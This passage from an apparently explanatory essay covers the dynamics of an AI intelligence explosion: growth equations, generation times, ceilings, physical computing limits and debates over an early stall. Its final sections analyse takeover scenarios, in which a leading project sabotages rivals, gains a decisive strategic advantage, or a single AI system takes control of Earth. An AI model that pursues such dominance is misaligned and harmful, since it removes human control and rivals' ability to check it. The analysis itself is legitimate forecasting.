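The rapid growth in the use of agents makes it hard to tell whether the feedback sustains itself. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Emberson finds the same trend with a more careful fit in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A weak feedback loop could sustain fast progress as long as companies keep adding computing power at this rate. If Naam is right, progress should slow once spending levels off, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep going on a constant budget.

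## Where an intelligence explosion would level off

If the feedback loop at an AI company became strong enough to sustain itself, progress would keep accelerating until something stopped it. Whether different systems would end at the same level depends on what stops the acceleration. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, models both the acceleration and the ways it could end.

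### Growth in rounds

Ord starts from an equation that economists use for growth:

dA/dt = kAʳ

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, A measures a system's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes the returns to ability, since doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2ʳ. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential but faster than a straight line. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite after a finite time. For example, if k is 1, r is 2 and A starts at 1, then A = 1/(1 − t). With t in months, A reaches 2 after half a month and becomes infinite after one month.

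Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. By the date when the equation reaches infinity, some factor it leaves out must have become dominant.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in rounds. A company trains a model, tests it and uses it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose the system in the example improved in monthly rounds instead, each adding A² to A. Its ability would start at 1 and rise to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five months. That is extremely fast, but A would still be finite after any number of months, because adding a finite number of finite gains gives a finite total.

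Reaching infinity by a definite date therefore requires shorter and shorter rounds. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the work of speeding them up. After the first doubling the AI systems work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years.

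Ord proves that A becomes infinite by a definite date if and only if the rounds' lengths have a finite sum and their gains have an infinite sum. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the lengths have an infinite sum, so A stays finite on every date even if each round multiplies ability by 2ᴬ. If the nth round takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ years, all the rounds together take about 101 years, so A becomes infinite by the end of that time even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

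A minimum round time makes the first condition impossible to meet. Suppose no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a week. The first seven rounds take 104, 52, 26, 13, 6.5, 3.25 and 1.625 weeks, or about 206 weeks. After that, speed doubles once a week. It rises by a factor of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ in the next year, but it never becomes infinite.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some kinds of improvement take decades, such as replacing the lithography process that prints the most advanced chips. Better training methods take months, and a better scaffold can take seconds. But the fast improvements change only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out if everything else stayed the same.

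Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by any finite date. Suppose a system's ability, A, were growing at 10% a month after one month, 20% a month after two, 30% a month after three, and so on. A would then grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the time in months, and would be about 150 times its starting value after ten months. Measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will be explosive, because slow growth can speed up later and fast growth can slow down.

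### The phases of an explosion

Ord finds it plausible that each round would improve ability by a fixed percentage. Growth would then go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
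4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If each round of improvement adds 10% to ability, one round a year gives growth of 10% a year, while one round a week multiplies ability by about 142 in a year. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, ability grows linearly in the third phase.

The length of each round affects when a system levels off, but not the level it reaches. A system whose rounds take at least a week and one whose rounds take at least a month could approach the same ceiling on very different dates. Whether systems converge on one level of intelligence therefore depends on their ceilings.

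### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six limits that could end an explosion. They differ in how many systems would share them:

| Ceiling | Example | Which systems share it | Would they converge in level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments | All | Yes, on the same tasks |
| Resources | The solar system has one star | Those with equal resources | Only if resources stay equal |
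| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip | Those that use the same type | Until one finds a better type |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network | Those that use the same type | Until one finds a better type |
| Training data | Knowledge that nobody has written down | Those with the same data | Only in skills that depend on shared data |
| Starting system | A weakness passed on by the seed AI | Often only descendants of one seed | Not across different seeds |

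Only the first ceiling applies to every system. A perfect reasoner could still lose an unbalanced game, such as a chess game it starts without a queen, and could not predict everything. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead takes measurements about 1,000 times as precise. More intelligence does not remove that requirement, so all forecasters with the same instruments face the same limit.

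The resource ceiling depends on the system's size. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but reaching them is slow. The volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, so a civilisation that expands at a steady speed for twice as long reaches about eight times as many stars. Two perfectly efficient systems could therefore still be unequal, as Turchin argued.

The leading AI companies all train neural networks on silicon chips. If their systems stopped improving at the limits of that type of hardware and algorithm, they might well converge on one level of intelligence. They would do so because they shared the same inventions rather than because they had reached a maximum of intelligence, and the first company to find a better type of chip or algorithm could leave the others behind. Leela's developers made a smaller advance of this kind when they replaced a type of network that had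 been holding the engine back.

Data are partly shared, since every company can read the public web but only a hospital and its partners can train on that hospital's records. Limits inherited from the starting systems favour convergence least, because they preserve the differences between those systems.

A system stops improving at the lowest ceiling it cannot get past. Suppose intelligence has a universal limit of 1,000, but one seed passes on a weakness that stops its descendants at 700, and another seed's descendants stop at 400. The universal limit then has no effect on either. Ord also mentions that a system's growing size or complexity might hold it back. This ceiling could also differ between designs, since a tidy program might keep improving after a tangled one had become too complicated to change.

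### A follower with the same ceiling, and one with a lower ceiling

The simplest equation for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation. With a ceiling of 1,000 and time in years, it is

dA/dt = A(1 − A/1000).

While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches 1,000, the bracket approaches 0 and growth slows to a stop.

Suppose a leader starts at 10 and a follower at 1. The table shows what happens if the follower has the same ceiling, and what happens if its ceiling is 500:

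| Year | Leader | Follower, ceiling 1,000 | Gap | Follower, ceiling 500 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 169 | 20 | 149 | 19 | 149 |
| 5 | 600 | 129 | 471 | 115 | 485 |
| 10 | 996 | 957 | 39 | 489 | 507 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

If the follower has the same ceiling as the leader, it follows the same path 2.3 years later. The gap between them grows to about 521 late in the sixth year and then closes. If the follower has the lower ceiling, the gap settles at 500.

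The choice of scale matters here too. Measured as a ratio, the leader's advantage over the follower with the same ceiling shrinks from the start. It falls from 10 times to 4.6 times in year 5 and 1.04 times in year 10.

In year 3 the follower is at 20 if it has the higher ceiling and 19 if it has the lower one, a difference too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect. The gaps between AI companies in 2026, whether widening or narrowing, are therefore weak evidence about where the companies would end up.

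Even a shared ceiling doesn't guarantee that every seed will reach it. Suppose systems with an ability below 5 make more harmful changes to themselves than helpful ones:

dA/dt = A(1 − A/1000)(A/5 − 1)

A system that starts at 10 still approaches 1,000, but one that starts at 1 declines towards 0. The Self-Taught Optimizer behaved somewhat like this, since its rewrites improved it with GPT-4 and made it worse with GPT-3.5.

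### How far away the physical limits are

Physics sets one ceiling that is the same for every design. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out how fast a one-kilogram computer could possibly run. To perform a logical operation, a physical system has to move from one distinguishable state to another. By a result in quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do so, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

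2E/πħ operations per second.

One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²). That energy limits it to about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Architecture makes no difference to this total. If an engineer spreads the energy over twice as many logic gates, each gate runs at half the speed. Two computers of equal mass therefore have the same limit, but a computer with twice the mass has twice the limit. The formula also covers only the number of operations, so one system could still use its operations much better than another.

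Lloyd warns that computers may never reach the limit. In an ordinary computer, almost all the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles and does no computing. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second. If one calculation counts as one operation, the limit for a kilogram of matter is at least 5 × 10³⁴ times the brain's rate.

Hutter also distinguishes between inward and outward explosions. An inward explosion turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers until no better kind is possible. An outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers of a fixed quality until no accessible matter remains. Two inward explosions with equal mass would end with the same computing power, but if two outward explosions competed for matter, the final computing power of each would depend on how much matter it got.

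Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further AI can improve. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a tenfold gain in either counts the same.

| Source of progress | Possible increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹² times | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses about how far software could surpass it |
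| Chip technology | About 200 times with current types, about 3 million times in all | Epoch AI's estimate for current types, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit |
| Chip production | About 300,000 times on Earth, and a billion times more in space | A 100 times larger share of energy and 3,000 times more energy, then the Sun's whole output |

The software figure starts from the estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations. In March 2025, Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. If each calculation is as useful as one in the brain, software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by learning as efficiently as a person does.

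Forethought then applies a second factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, much of what they study could be better, and evolution probably did not find the best possible way to learn. Multiplied together, the two factors give 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹² in orders of magnitude.

The second factor is very uncertain. It comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). One of them says in a comment on the paper that they interviewed people and asked them to guess, and agrees that a much wider range would be fair.

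Not all of these limits would lead to convergence. Any company could in principle reach the limits on software and chip technology, but the limit on production depends on who controls the energy. Systems could also differ widely if they used different types of chip. A system that reached the limit for all ordinary chips could do about 15,000 times as much computation per joule as one that never got past current types. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed that limit.

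Effective compute also differs from ability. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at work that can't be scored automatically. Two systems could both make every possible efficiency gain and still differ in how well they do such work.

### A best program for each budget

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed whether intelligence has a limit, both with and without a cap on computing. With a fixed amount of computing, say 10⁴⁰ operations, there are only finitely many ways to arrange the operations, so one must be the best by any given standard, or several must tie. If program length and computing are unlimited, Christiano thinks there is probably no best program.

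Christiano adds that a given goal does have a best course of action. But finding it could mean simulating every universe the system might be in, which no physical computer could do. Similarly, AIXI is a theoretical agent defined to choose the best actions, but no physical computer could run it.

The budget matters because a larger one allows more programs. For example, there are about a million programs of exactly 20 bits, so at least one of them gets the highest score on any fixed test with a time limit. If the budget rises to 21 bits, about two million more programs become available, and one of these may score higher. Similarly, a company that doubles its computing power may raise its own maximum.

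Systems with equal computing power therefore have the same maximum intelligence if they are all measured by the same standard. As with Yampolskiy's smallest program, they could still end up with different programs, because several programs might tie for best or the search might be too large to finish.

### Whether growth would stall early

All these limits are so distant that they might never matter. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that AI systems will improve themselves, at an accelerating pace, to orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence:

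- Sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs very strong evidence. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research productivity behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, fell by a factor of 18.
- One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a program's running time can shrink to nothing but the rest cannot change, the program becomes at most ten times faster.
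- Growth runs into physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Ability grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains.

Thorstad also finds the main arguments for an explosion too weak to outweigh these reasons. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers always produce at least proportionally more intelligent systems, citing how much more Alan Turing designed than an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, cannot show that the pattern would last through many rounds of self-improvement.

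Nick Bostrom's model assumes that improvement gets easier as a system becomes more intelligent. He based this on Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had sustained its steady pace. Thorstad points out that the effort needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold.

The main reply is that diminishing returns are already part of the growth equation. In the version for AI research that Ord discusses, with the number of chips held constant, the exponent is

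r = 1 + λ − β.

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra research comes from extra labour. The labour comes from AI, so more efficient software also means more researchers. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.25 and growth accelerates even though each idea is harder to find than the last. If β is 1, r is 0.75 and growth is slower than exponential but has no ceiling. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find for AI as well as for people, so growth accelerates only if the number of AI researchers rises fast enough to compensate.

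Researchers disagree about whether software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Christiano put the chance that this is possible at about 50%. He says it depends on whether doubling research effort at least doubles the software's efficiency. Past efficiency gains also depended on a growing supply of hardware, so software research might achieve less if that supply were fixed.

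Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, read the evidence more favourably and conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They find possible ways around two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the cost of experiments. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* also considers very rapid improvement plausible once AI does all AI research, because it isn't clear that the bottlenecks are strong enough to prevent it.

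Thorstad's case is stronger against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude than against a large jump that then stops. His example of a bottleneck allows a tenfold speed-up, and Ord notes that research at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is some evidence against an early stall, but it covers only one year, and Thorstad's objection to Chalmers also applies to it.

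An early slowdown could bring systems' abilities closer together even without a ceiling. Suppose a system's ability is the square root of the number of years since it started, and a follower starts ten years after the leader. In year 20 their abilities are 4.5 and 3.2. In year 1,000 they are 31.6 and 31.5, and both are still rising. Growth is this slow only if each doubling of ability halves the speed of further improvement. The gap would stay the same if growth were linear and widen if it were exponential.

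### Catching up or taking control

A follower can reach a shared ceiling only if the leader lets it continue. In the logistic example, the follower with the same ceiling has about a fifth of the leader's ability in year 5 and almost equals it by year 15. The leader could use those ten years to buy up chips, sabotage the follower's research or persuade governments to shut the follower down.

Bostrom argues that if the rise to superintelligence took between minutes and a few years, a single project would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. That project could then become a singleton, the single decision-maker at the global level. Thorstad observes that slower growth weakens this argument because it gives rivals more time to compete and everyone else more time to react.

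Ord's minimum round time also affects how far ahead the leader gets. Suppose the leader's ability after t months were 12/(12 − t), which approaches infinity at month 12, and a rival were one month behind. The leader would be twice as able as the rival at month 11 and 11 times as able at month 11.9, and the ratio would keep growing without limit. With exponential growth, a fixed lag gives a fixed ratio, but it can still be enormous. If ability doubled every week, the leader would be 8,192 times as able as a rival 13 weeks behind. The best open models of December 2026 were about 13 weeks behind the best closed ones, though ability was growing far more slowly than in this example.

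Whoever leads in software would still need chips, energy and factories to control the world. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, and one that also involves making chips to spread power over many countries and industries. Forethought estimates that the second kind could increase effective compute by a factor of about 10²³ using energy available on Earth, compared with 10¹² for software alone.

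Control of resources could make a temporary lead permanent. If the leader took 90% of the available matter and energy and the follower got 10%, the leader would still have nine times as much computing power even if both eventually used their shares perfectly.

Bostrom calls the end of this process technological maturity, which he defined in 2013 as having capabilities that give a civilisation close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve. He had earlier conjectured that a civilisation that doesn't effectively stop developing technology will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, civilisations with very different histories would approach the same maximum, because the same laws of physics apply to all of them.

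The conjecture implies that limits set by a type of chip or a flaw in the first AI system are temporary. That is plausible for a civilisation with many competing projects and millions of years, but much less so for a single AI system that nobody can repair or replace. Bostrom also allows for failure, and lists permanent stagnation below technological maturity as one kind of existential catastrophe.

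Even if the conjecture is right, mature civilisations could still have different designs and goals. Two could capture nearly all the light of their stars with different machines and use the energy for opposite purposes. If one AI system took control of Earth early on, rival projects there would never mature, so Bostrom's convergence could occur only between that system's civilisation and others around distant stars.
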